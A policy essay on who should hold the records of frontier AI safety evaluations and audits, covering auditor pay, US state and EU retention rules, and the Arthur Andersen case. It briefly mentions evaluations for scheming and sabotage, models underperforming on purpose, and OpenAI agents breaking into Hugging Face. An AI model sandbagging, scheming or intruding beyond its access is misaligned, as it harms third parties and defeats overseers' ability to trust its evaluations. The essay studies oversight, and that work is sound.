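# Who should hold the records of frontier AI safety evaluations, and what happens when the developer pays the auditor

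## What a safety evaluation leaves behind, and who is involved

In a safety evaluation, researchers test an AI model to find out what harm it could do, or help someone do, and whether its safeguards hold. The company that built the model (the developer) usually runs many of these tests itself. Developers also bring in outsiders, because a company has an obvious interest in the results of its own tests. The outsiders work largely with confidential material, and the public sees only their report. How far anyone should trust that report depends a good deal on who keeps the evidence behind it and who paid the people who wrote it.

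*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier" for general-purpose models that are at most a year behind the best in existence, judged on a wide range of benchmarks, which are standard collections of test tasks. A model can therefore drop out of the frontier without changing, as better ones appear. The newest models get the most scrutiny because people have had the least time to learn what they can do. In September 2026, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

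### Testing a model and auditing a company

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" runs together two jobs that are worth keeping apart.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the developers' own industry body, describes two stages of testing a model. Evaluators first test its capabilities, such as whether it could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. For these tests they want a version with few safeguards or none, since a determined attacker may find a way to get round any safeguards. If the model crosses a danger threshold, the developer adds safeguards, and evaluators test the model with these switched on to see whether they work. Evaluators also test how the model itself behaves. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, an index of that evaluator's work, lists an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage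 and scheming (the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend).

An outsider can also check tests that the developer has already run, but this requires records. The Frontier Model Forum notes that to repeat a test, an assessor may need a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. To review a method without repeating the test, the assessor needs the test specifications and the statistical methods. Reviewing the whole argument for releasing a model requires still more, including the thresholds the developer set and the evidence it relied on.

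Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a stated standard. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model refuses two thirds of dangerous requests. An auditor would want to know whether the developer's own policy allows a release at that rate, who made the release decision, and whether that person had seen the figure. Answering these questions requires meeting minutes, internal messages and interviews, which a test of the model does not produce.

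Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even thorough testing of a model is not enough. Outside evaluators have often received only the final version, shortly before release, while some of the worst risks may arise when a developer uses an unreleased model internally. Many risks also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo's example is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo has been preparing to work as an embedded evaluator and so has a stake in the conclusion, but the point about timing does not depend on that stake.

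Audits also vary in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide, while at the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

### One evaluation, from contract to report

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one evaluation in fair detail. SecureBio is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship model in June 2026, when the company released it to a limited set of trusted organisations.

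OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Under one contract, the tester's own work product, the contract's terms and outputs from unreleased models are all OpenAI's confidential information. The tester may use its work for non-commercial research and publication, but must first get OpenAI's written approval of the text. OpenAI says it reviews the text for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the results.

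SecureBio had access to several checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and reported results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". The wording is careful because a tester who reaches a model through the developer's interface sees its answers but has to take the developer's word for which version produced them. SecureBio also tested a "railfree" variant of that checkpoint, without the learned habit of refusing harmful requests, and OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions.

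SecureBio then tested the model with four benchmarks of biological knowledge, three sets of longer tasks that involved writing code and using scientific software, and open-ended questioning by its own experts. On World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold, the model scored 68%, about nine percentage points above its predecessor GPT-5.5. That score comes from at least ten runs through the test, and each run leaves transcripts of questions and answers. Because the answers are open responses, someone also had to write rules for marking them. Scores also depend on the set-up. SecureBio gives separate scores for the model without Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model carry out coding tasks, and a reader who doesn't know which set-up produced each score may mistake a difference in set-up for a difference between models.

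The experts' part of the work is harder to reconstruct. They judged that the model gave "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", or real help to specialists on work with both peaceful and harmful uses. That judgement is not in any table of scores, so anyone who wanted to check it would need the conversations and the experts' notes.

Some of the material is dangerous in itself. In one task, the model had to design genetic sequences that would evade the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. The railfree variant reliably found a known method that evades one commercial screening algorithm, though SecureBio considered the method inconvenient in practice. A complete transcript of those attempts would be excellent evidence, but it would be unsafe to publish.

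Testing continued after the limited release. With its safeguards restored, the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, compared with over 90% for the best performers, and correctly answered 99% of safe prompts.

The last step is writing up the results. In its published principles for model assessment, SecureBio says that it sends the developer a draft so that the developer can point out confidential business information, but that developers have no authority to redact results to hide poor performance. That principle is hard to reconcile with a contract that requires the developer's written approval before publication, and it is unclear which would prevail in a dispute. For Sol, SecureBio put a full technical report on its website and a short summary on its blog. Developers often summarise outside tests in a system card, the document they issue with a new model.

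An evaluation of this kind produces ten types of records. The right-hand column of the table assumes the usual arrangement, in which the evaluator accesses the model through the developer's systems.

| Record | What it contains | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Questions and tasks | Evaluator; the developer's systems also receive each item put to the model |
| Identity of the model version | The exact checkpoint, and which safeguards were on | Developer; the evaluator has a name or label |
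| Settings | Tools, surrounding software, reasoning level, number of attempts | Evaluator for its own set-up; developer for its servers |
| Transcripts | Prompts, answers, actions, sometimes the model's reasoning | Both; developer alone for any reasoning it does not share |
| Scoring code | Answer keys, marking rules, grading programs | Evaluator |
| Scores | Results for each task and overall | Evaluator in full; developer sometimes only in summary |
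| Working papers | Notes, analyses, expert judgements | Evaluator |
| Correspondence and drafts | The contract, messages, comments on draft reports | Each side has its own copies |
| Full report | Methods, results, limits, conclusions | Both |
| Public version | Whatever remains after redaction and summary | Everyone |

Developers and evaluators can depart from these defaults. OpenAI grants some testers "zero-data retention", meaning it does not store the prompts and answers, and the evaluator may then have the only transcripts. It has also given several evaluators direct access to the model's reasoning, which helps them spot a model that underperforms on purpose. SecureBio keeps some test items to itself and withholds the marking information for others. A developer that had both the items and the marking information could train its next model to pass. So neither side normally has all the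 records, and a side that holds a record may not be free to share it.

### The parties

The developers have the models and, at present, most of the bargaining power. SecureBio reported, in a disclosure that NPR describes, that it got four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model after OpenAI had agreed to five. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that companies were working out the norms themselves, with "no one forcing them to work with third-party experts".

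Small organisations do much of the outside testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete unaided. Transluce is a non-profit research group whose head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind AEF-1. Apollo Research specialises in studying deceptive behaviour in AI systems and also offers a monitoring tool called Watcher. Brundage now leads AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that works on auditing standards and has carried out an audit at Google DeepMind.

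Commercial firms are also involved. Irregular, a security company, assessed GPT-5 for OpenAI. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, whose evaluators are to have access much like employees'. Accountancy firms are relevant mainly as a precedent, because they have long examined confidential company records and published opinions on them. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

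Governments both test models and regulate their developers. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release, under agreements that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes as voluntary. Developers have fixed problems found in these tests. Both countries also belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which now concentrates on the science of evaluation, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Regulators can demand access that the institutes have to request. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may require access to a model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed draft rules that would extend this power to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and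 to every level of access that the developer's own staff have.

Everyone else sees the public version. This group includes customers, insurers, investors, and people who never chose to use the model but may be harmed if it goes wrong.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors distinguish two kinds of independence that also apply to AI evaluators. An auditor or evaluator is independent in fact when its judgement is free of influence. It is independent in appearance when an outsider who knows about its income and connections would also see its judgement as free of influence. Much of the argument is about independence in appearance because nobody can directly observe independence in fact.

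Benefits other than fees can also threaten an evaluator's independence. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits for using their models. Accenture has a second business relationship with Anthropic, to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in other companies. An informed outsider could reasonably ask about these ties, though they don't prove that anyone has slanted a finding.

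Evaluators who take no money from developers can also appear biased. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned with the dangers of AI. Critics of the movement may suspect such evaluators of bias against developers.

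### One contract, two questions

Unless a statute fixes the terms, the contract that sets the evaluator's fee usually also sets what the evaluator may see, which records it may keep and what it may publish. An evaluator that needs the income therefore negotiates all of these together with its fee. Who holds the records also affects the influence of payment, because an auditor who goes easy on a paying client runs a greater risk if somebody else can later open the file.

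## What the law requires developers and auditors to keep

Evaluation records can be re-examined only if the developer or the auditor has kept them, so it matters who is legally required to keep what. By late 2026, three American states (California, New York and Illinois) had laws aimed at frontier developers. The laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such models and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each of these companies must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Only Illinois requires an outside auditor to check compliance.

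### Illinois: the developer keeps the report

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally Senate Bill 315) on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, an analysis from the law firm Skadden. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act. A company that first qualifies later has 90 days from the date it qualifies.

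Section 10 requires developers to publish and follow a framework and to publish a transparency report with each new model. It also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could check all of this without testing a model, but could hardly tell whether a developer applied its own danger thresholds without seeing the test results. The records of earlier evaluations therefore become evidence in the audit.

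In the report, the auditor must judge whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor must also set out the method, the kind of information reviewed, the people who did the work and any conflicts of interest they have. The lead auditor signs the report.

The developer must keep an unredacted copy of this report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". The phrase "a frontier model" is ambiguous because an audit covers a company and may involve several models. The five years could begin when the developer withdraws the last model that the audit covered, or only once the developer has no frontier model on the market. Under the second reading, a company that stays in business could have to keep the report for decades.

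Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must put a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. The developer makes the redactions and may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed text for five years.

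State officials can ask the developer for access to the report, but the Act entitles them to see it only "with redactions". The Illinois General Assembly still exempted from public requests under the state's Freedom of Information Act any unredacted reports and auditors' working papers that "come into the possession" of the Agency or the Attorney General. Legislators presumably expected officials to obtain some of these documents in another way, such as through a lawsuit.

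The Act mentions working papers only in that exemption, and no clause requires the auditor or the developer to keep them. The closest requirement is that audits be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have standards of that name, which include rules on documentation, and a court might decide that the same rules apply here. But the Act does not name particular standards for audits of AI developers, and its rules on access make it harder to keep anything.

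The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. But to protect its secrets or public safety, the developer may restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials" and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. If the developer used these powers fully, the auditor would keep little more than a signed report and would have to rely on memory for the evidence. The auditor probably could not meet a serious documentation standard under those conditions unless the developer kept the papers, which it has no duty to do.

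The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but losing the unredacted report is not among the violations the Act penalizes. Those include failing to have the audit done, failing to publish or transmit a required document, and breaking the developer's own framework. A developer that promised in its framework to keep evaluation records for ten years would therefore risk a penalty if it deleted them early, but the Act does not require it to make that promise.

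Under the law, a developer may not hire an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results of the audit.

The Act does not define "financial interest". An auditor that owned shares in the developer would have one. The audit fee can't count, since the Act's next sentence permits it. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the law firm McDermott's analysis of the bill before it was signed, likewise describes it as barring any financial interest between the parties apart from payment for the service. Other ties are harder to classify, such as Accenture's business promoting Anthropic's tools or AVERI's free model credits. The Act might rule out both if read strictly, as McDermott's phrasing suggests, but would allow both if "interest" means only ownership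 or investment.

The ban on contingent fees is clearer. It prohibits a bonus for a favourable report, but its wording does not cover the prospect of another contract next year, even though the developer chooses its auditor and the Act does not limit how many years the same auditor may serve.

If the state agency designates a federal law with substantially equivalent or stricter requirements, including on audits, a developer may declare that it will comply with that law instead of these state rules.

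### California: a ten-year rule for audits that nobody has to commission

California has started by regulating auditors. Two laws completed their passage on 9 September 2026, the first of which is Assembly Bill 1405, chapter 178 of that year's statutes. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, reproduces the enacted text in *AB 1405* (2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency.

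A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has put in place for an AI system or model and that are "necessary for compliance with state law". This definition excludes much safety testing. SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol mostly measured what the model could do, and such tests probably would not count. An audit of whether OpenAI had followed its own framework probably would count, because California law requires the company to have a framework and comply with it. Tests of safeguards are a borderline case. If a developer promises in its framework to filter dangerous biology questions, the filter is arguably a system it needs in order to comply.

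An earlier version of the companion law defined a covered audit as an assessment of whether a system or model met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators replaced that definition, which addressed the model more directly, with the wording about internal controls.

Under AB 1405, a registered auditor must give the audited company a report that contains the results and "any documentation necessary to demonstrate the basis of those results". The auditor must keep the report and that documentation for at least ten years. This is the only rule in the three states' laws that requires an outside auditor to keep supporting evidence. The developer also receives a copy, but AB 1405 does not require the developer to keep it.

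The rule covers less than a complete set of working papers. If an auditor ran an analysis that pointed to a problem, decided that it was unreliable and left it out, the analysis would not obviously be "necessary to demonstrate the basis" of the conclusion. But someone who suspected a lenient audit would want to see it. The same is true of drafts and correspondence.

AB 1405 also does not require anyone to publish the audit report or send it to the state. In CalMatters' text of the bill, if someone reports an auditor for a violation, the Government Operations Agency may obtain the information it reasonably needs to investigate, and may remove the auditor from the register. The audit report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access available to the auditor. If a client forbade copying, the auditor would therefore have to disclose any material gap that resulted, but only to the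 client.

AB 1405 bars an auditor who has an interest or relationship that would "reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. This covers business and employment ties as well as financial ones, so it is broader than the short phrase Illinois uses. Reasonable compensation for the audit is not by itself a prohibited interest. The law does not expressly ban contingent fees, though a fee that depended on a favourable result would presumably fail the general test. An individual auditor may not seek or accept a job with the audited company while working on the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred the auditor from accepting such a job for 12 months after the audit ended.

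Licensed accountants may satisfy the rules on independence and report content by following their own profession's standards. The ten-year retention rule has no such exception, so it applies to them too.

The second law, Senate Bill 813 (chapter 179), creates a special status for auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The Government Operations Agency must set the criteria for these "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. Under the enacted text published by CalMatters, such an organisation may accept payment "at reasonable market rates" from the party it assesses, but not on terms that make any payment, or its amount, depend on the results.

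SB 813 requires each verification organisation to send the agency and the legislature an annual report that summarises its standards and methods and describes relevant changes in its funding or governance. If the organisation redacts the report, it must keep the redacted information for five years. This retention rule does not cover evaluation transcripts, scores or working papers. For those, SB 813 requires only that the agency's procedures for suspending or terminating an organisation's status take account of a failure to "maintain adequate documentation". It does not define "adequate".

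A verification organisation that conducts a covered AI audit after 2028 will also come under the ten-year rule in AB 1405. But SB 813 does not require these organisations to audit legal compliance. One that only tested models for dangerous capabilities could fall outside the ten-year rule, although its records would be more useful than a compliance auditor's for judging whether a model was safe.

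So far, frontier developers have not been required to undergo any audit to which the ten-year rule would apply. AB 1405 regulates covered audits without requiring one, and SB 813 states that nothing in its chapter obliges a developer to undergo one. SB 53, California's main law on frontier models, requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and New York has the same requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a law firm's comparison of the three states, calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". A developer would have to follow whatever arrangement its framework described, whether that was an annual audit or something looser.

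### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: five years for redacted text

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a frontier developer redact documents that the law requires it to publish, on the same grounds as in Illinois. The developer must describe and justify any redaction where possible, and "retain the unredacted information for five years". The text does not specify when the five years begin.

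The duty to keep records applies only when a developer redacts something. A large developer must publish its framework and, with each new model, summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Suppose an evaluator delivers a 40-page report and the developer summarises it in two sentences. The developer has shortened the report without redacting anything, so SB 53 does not require it to keep the full report. The law also does not require the evaluator to keep it.

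The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same rule in almost the same words. It has no rule on auditors' pay because it doesn't require an audit. As with SB 53, large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but they don't have to attach the underlying test records.

New York nearly had a much stronger rule. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes the version that preceded the final amendments. It would have required developers to document and retain detailed test results, and to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. The legislature repealed that text and replaced it with the present one. Lawmakers also dropped an independent audit requirement, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety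 Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. Under the earlier version, New York would have been the only one of the three states to directly require developers to keep their test results.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives rulemaking power to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That office might try to restore some duty to keep records by regulation, but developers would have an obvious objection, since legislators chose to remove one.

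### The European Union: ten years for a description of the tests

Under Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation covers how the provider trained and tested the model and the results of the model's evaluation. The provider must supply it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", the documentation must also describe in detail the evaluation strategies and results and, where applicable, internal or external adversarial testing.

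Article 53 sets no retention period in years. Under Article 54, a provider established outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it, and the representative must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. If an American developer has no EU establishment, a separate legal person within reach of European regulators therefore holds a copy. None of the three American states has such an arrangement.

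The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories keep detailed descriptions of their model evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after release. They are also expected to have independent outside evaluators test the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

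This goes further on test results than anything in the American laws, and a regulator can ask to see the material. But it apparently requires only a description of the evaluation, so a developer could write an excellent account of its prompts, scoring and results, delete every transcript, and still comply. The ten-year duty falls on the developer or its representative, not on the outside evaluator who did the testing.

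### The rules side by side

| Law | Who must keep what | For how long | Who receives a copy | Auditor's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developer: the unredacted audit report | While "a frontier model" is deployed, plus 5 years | Public, state agency and Attorney General, all redacted | Developer may pay; no contingent fee; no "financial interest" between the parties |
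| California AB 1405 (from 2029) | Registered auditor: the report and the documents that support its results | At least 10 years | Audited company | Reasonable compensation allowed; no interest likely to impair independence |
| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | Verification organisation: text redacted from its own annual report | 5 years | State agency and legislature receive the annual report | Market rates allowed; no contingent fee |
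| California SB 53 | Developer: text redacted from documents it must publish | 5 years | Public receives the redacted version | No rule |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developer: text redacted from documents it must publish | 5 years | Public receives the redacted version | No rule |
| EU AI Act | Developer: technical documentation, including evaluation results; its EU representative holds a copy | 10 years for the representative's copy | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No fee rule in Articles 53 to 55 |
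| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developer: detailed descriptions of evaluations and safeguards | At least 10 years after release | AI Office, on request | No fee rule in its documentation measure |

### An Illinois audit in 2028, one year on

A hypothetical developer has two frontier models on the market. In January 2028, an outside evaluator finds that the newer one, before its release, refuses 70% of dangerous biology requests. The developer's framework requires "strong safeguards" for such a model, and a committee decides that 70% is good enough. In March, the developer hires an audit firm for its first audit under the Illinois Act.

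The auditors spend three weeks in the developer's offices. They read the evaluator's full report and the minutes of the committee meeting, and interview the people who made the decision. For security reasons, the developer lets them take notes only on its own laptops. Their first draft describes the release as a material deviation from the framework. The developer objects that "strong" was always meant as a relative term, and after some correspondence the auditors conclude that the developer substantially complied. They deliver the signed report on 1 June. By 1 July the developer has published the summary and the redacted copy, and sent the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General.

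A year later, in June 2029, the final report is easy to trace. The developer has the unredacted text because the Act requires it to keep it. State officials have the redacted copy, and so does anyone who saved it from the website. The Act doesn't specify how long the developer must keep the redacted copy online.

Whether anyone can find the evidence behind the report depends on contracts and habits. The auditors' notes stayed on the developer's laptops, which the developer was free to wipe when the auditors left. The audit firm may not have a copy of its own report, because only the developer has a duty to keep one and the contract could require the firm to return everything. The committee's minutes will still exist if the company normally keeps minutes, and so will the draft that called the release a material deviation if somebody happened to save the emails.

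The evaluator probably still has its test items, scoring code and expert notes, and the transcripts if its contract allows. The developer may have the transcripts too, unless it agreed to zero-data retention. The developer also decides whether to keep the exact version of the model that was tested. If it has deleted that version, nobody can repeat the test, even with good notes. The Illinois Act doesn't cover any of these records.

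It doesn't cover the audit contract or the invoices either. The Act prohibits contingent fees, but the developer does not have to file the contract with the state, and the report does not have to disclose the fee. Anyone else would have to take the parties' word that the fee did not depend on the auditors' conclusions.

The other laws add little to this audit. California's registration system began in January 2029, after the auditors had finished, and AB 1405 has no clause that clearly covers earlier work. SB 53 and the RAISE Act protect only what the developer redacted from its published documents. If the developer also sells the model in Europe and has signed the Code of Practice, it must still have a detailed description of the January tests and their results. The AI Office could ask for that description, but the Illinois Act gives the state's Attorney General no equivalent right.

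Suppose that in the same month somebody uses the model to try to make a biological weapon, and the Attorney General's lawyers want to know how the auditors reached their conclusion. They can read the public report, which describes the method and the kinds of information the auditors reviewed. To see the January results, the minutes or the first draft, they would need investigative powers from outside the Act. A general duty to preserve evidence usually begins only when a company has reason to expect an investigation or a lawsuit. If the developer routinely cleared its laptops and old emails in the autumn of 2028, before anyone had a reason to ask for them, it would not have violated the Illinois Act.

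## Choosing who holds each record

The law leaves most evaluation records to contracts and habit, so the people who arrange an audit have to choose who holds each one. The developer, the private auditor or evaluator, or a government body could keep the record. An independent repository could hold it in escrow and release it only on conditions that the parties set in advance. Several of these holders could also each keep a copy. Six tests help compare these options.

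| Test | Developer | Private auditor or evaluator | Government body | Independent repository | Copies split among several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it delete or alter records unseen? | Yes, if it has the only copy | Yes, if it has the only copy | Yes, though official record-keeping rules make it harder | Yes, if it has the only copy | Not easily, since another copy would differ |
| Can it protect them from theft? | Usually well | Varies; often limited in small organisations | Well on classified systems, but an attractive target | Depends on its budget; many companies' secrets in one place | Only as well as the weakest holder |
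| Will it outlast the retention period? | Probably, if large | Uncertain | Probably, though its mission may change | Only with money set aside | Very likely that one copy survives |
| Can a regulator or court compel it? | Yes, if within reach | Yes, if within reach | Usually, though it may claim secrecy | Yes, and the deposit agreement can prepare for this | Yes, with several places to ask |
| Do public-records laws reach it? | No | No | Yes, with exemptions | Not if private | Only the government's copy |
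| Does it care what the records show? | Strongly | Yes, because they also show how well it did its job | Sometimes | Little, unless developers fund it | Yes, but the holders' interests differ |

The developer holds the records by default, and in some ways it is a good choice. It already has to protect its model weights, which are worth far more to a thief than test results, and a company with revenue above $500 million will probably outlive a small non-profit. But the developer has a stake in what the records show. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer may gain from giving outside evaluators a different version of the model from the one customers get. If the developer also has the only record of which version was tested, nobody else can prove the swap.

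### The case for and against the auditor

If the auditor holds the file, the developer can't lose or quietly alter an awkward result. The auditor also needs the working papers in that file, because without them it will struggle to defend its report to a regulator or a court. It can also explain what the papers mean, including why the team discarded a particular run, and transcripts are much less useful without that explanation.

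Brundage and colleagues favour using private auditors over relying entirely on governments, which may lack the necessary expertise, capacity and agility. They add that companies already share secrets under contract with financial auditors, possible buyers and penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in the companies' computer systems. So confidentiality alone is a poor reason to deny an auditor access to the evidence.

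One objection to private custody is that public-records law doesn't cover a private auditor's files. A journalist can ask an agency for its records but has no such right against a private firm, which can ignore the request. Defenders of private custody can reply that a request to an agency would usually fail anyway, because evaluation records are full of trade secrets and hazardous detail. Illinois has exempted unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public requests even when the state has them. This reply is good for transcripts of biology tests but weaker for correspondence about the scope of an audit or changes to its conclusion, because an agency might release a redacted copy and the journalist could challenge a refusal.

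Security is a harder problem. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks that arise when developers let outsiders work with closed models. Three of these apply to stored records: accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. The paper was written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, which has its own reasons to worry about what outsiders take away. But evaluators as well as developers took part in its workshops, and these risks are common to any small organisation with valuable files.

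Hurel and colleagues recommend data minimisation (holding no more than the work requires) and time-bound access, among other principles. An auditor that applied both strictly might delete most of its files soon after the audit, which would defeat a ten-year retention period. The contract can reduce this conflict by setting separate rules for access and storage. When the audit ends, the auditor loses its login to the developer's systems but keeps an encrypted archive, disconnected from its everyday network. The auditor does not need a copy of the model weights at any stage.

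Small auditors may also run out of money. A contract can name a successor to take over the archive and set aside money for storage at the start. This costs little compared with the audit, but the parties must arrange it while the auditor is still solvent.

The remaining objection is that an auditor may want to hide its own failure. If a model it approved later causes harm, its working papers may show that it missed a warning or made a concession to the client. An auditor that destroys its papers also destroys its defence and risks its reputation, but Arthur Andersen's staff shredded the firm's papers despite those risks.

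### Arthur Andersen and the Enron papers

Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm with about 85,000 partners and employees, audited the energy company Enron. In June 2001 it settled fraud charges brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, over its audits of another client, Waste Management. The firm paid a $7 million fine, and the settlement permanently barred it from further violations of securities law. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) reports the government's view that Andersen later destroyed Enron papers partly to avoid a finding that it had broken the settlement's terms. The papers were also likely to be embarrassing, because Andersen had let Enron's managers overrule Andersen's specialists on technical accounting questions.

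Under Arthur Andersen's document policy, auditors were to keep a central file of final working papers and discard unnecessary drafts and notes, according to Mondaq's *Arthur Andersen’s Victory Too Little Too Late*. Brickey reports that the firm had rarely mentioned the policy and never enforced it.

That changed in October 2001. On October 10, a partner named Michael Odom urged 89 employees at a meeting, ten of them from the Enron team, to follow the policy. Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Project Corporate Counsel Part II* quotes him as saying that if staff destroyed documents in the normal course of the policy and somebody sued the next day, "that's great", because whatever might have been of interest was "gone and irretrievable".

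Two days later Nancy Temple, a lawyer at the firm, emailed Odom to suggest that he remind the Enron team about the policy. She had written a few days earlier that an SEC investigation of Andersen was "highly probable", according to ABA Journal's *Of Motives and Memos*. She opened a file to track Enron litigation 21 minutes after sending the email, Brickey notes, though she denied that concern about litigation had played a role.

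On 16 October Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. By the 19th Andersen knew that the SEC had begun an inquiry. On the 23rd David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, called an urgent meeting, and staff in Houston began shredding documents on a large scale. Partners in Chicago and London also shredded papers and deleted computer files.

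According to the ABA Journal, Andersen's staff destroyed more than two tons of paper in the four weeks or so after Temple's email. They also deleted thousands of emails. The SEC's subpoena arrived on 8 November. The next day Duncan's secretary emailed staff telling them to stop, and according to one account she also taped a notice to the office shredder.

Andersen reported the destruction to the authorities in January 2002 and dismissed Duncan. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice in March. Its lawyers argued that the shredding was routine, although the firm's press release had described an "expedited effort" to destroy Enron documents. They also argued that nobody had shown the lost papers contained anything incriminating. The Justice Department replied that under such a test, more successful destruction would make prosecution less likely. Anyone who relies on a single custodian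 has the same difficulty, because once the only copy is gone, nobody can use its contents to show that the loss mattered.

A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002, and by the end of August the firm had closed its public auditing practice. That summer Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. Section 802 made it a crime to knowingly destroy or falsify records with intent to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that was only anticipated. A company could therefore be guilty even if it shredded records before receiving a subpoena.

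Congress also told the SEC to write rules on how long auditors must keep their records. The SEC (2003) required auditors of listed companies to keep working papers for seven years after the audit ends, along with correspondence and other records that contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data about the audit. The rule covers much of what Andersen's policy had required staff to throw away. For example, an auditor must keep a draft memo that calls a transaction improper, because it contains an opinion, even if the final report takes the opposite view. California requires AI auditors to keep records for longer, but only those necessary to show the basis of the results.

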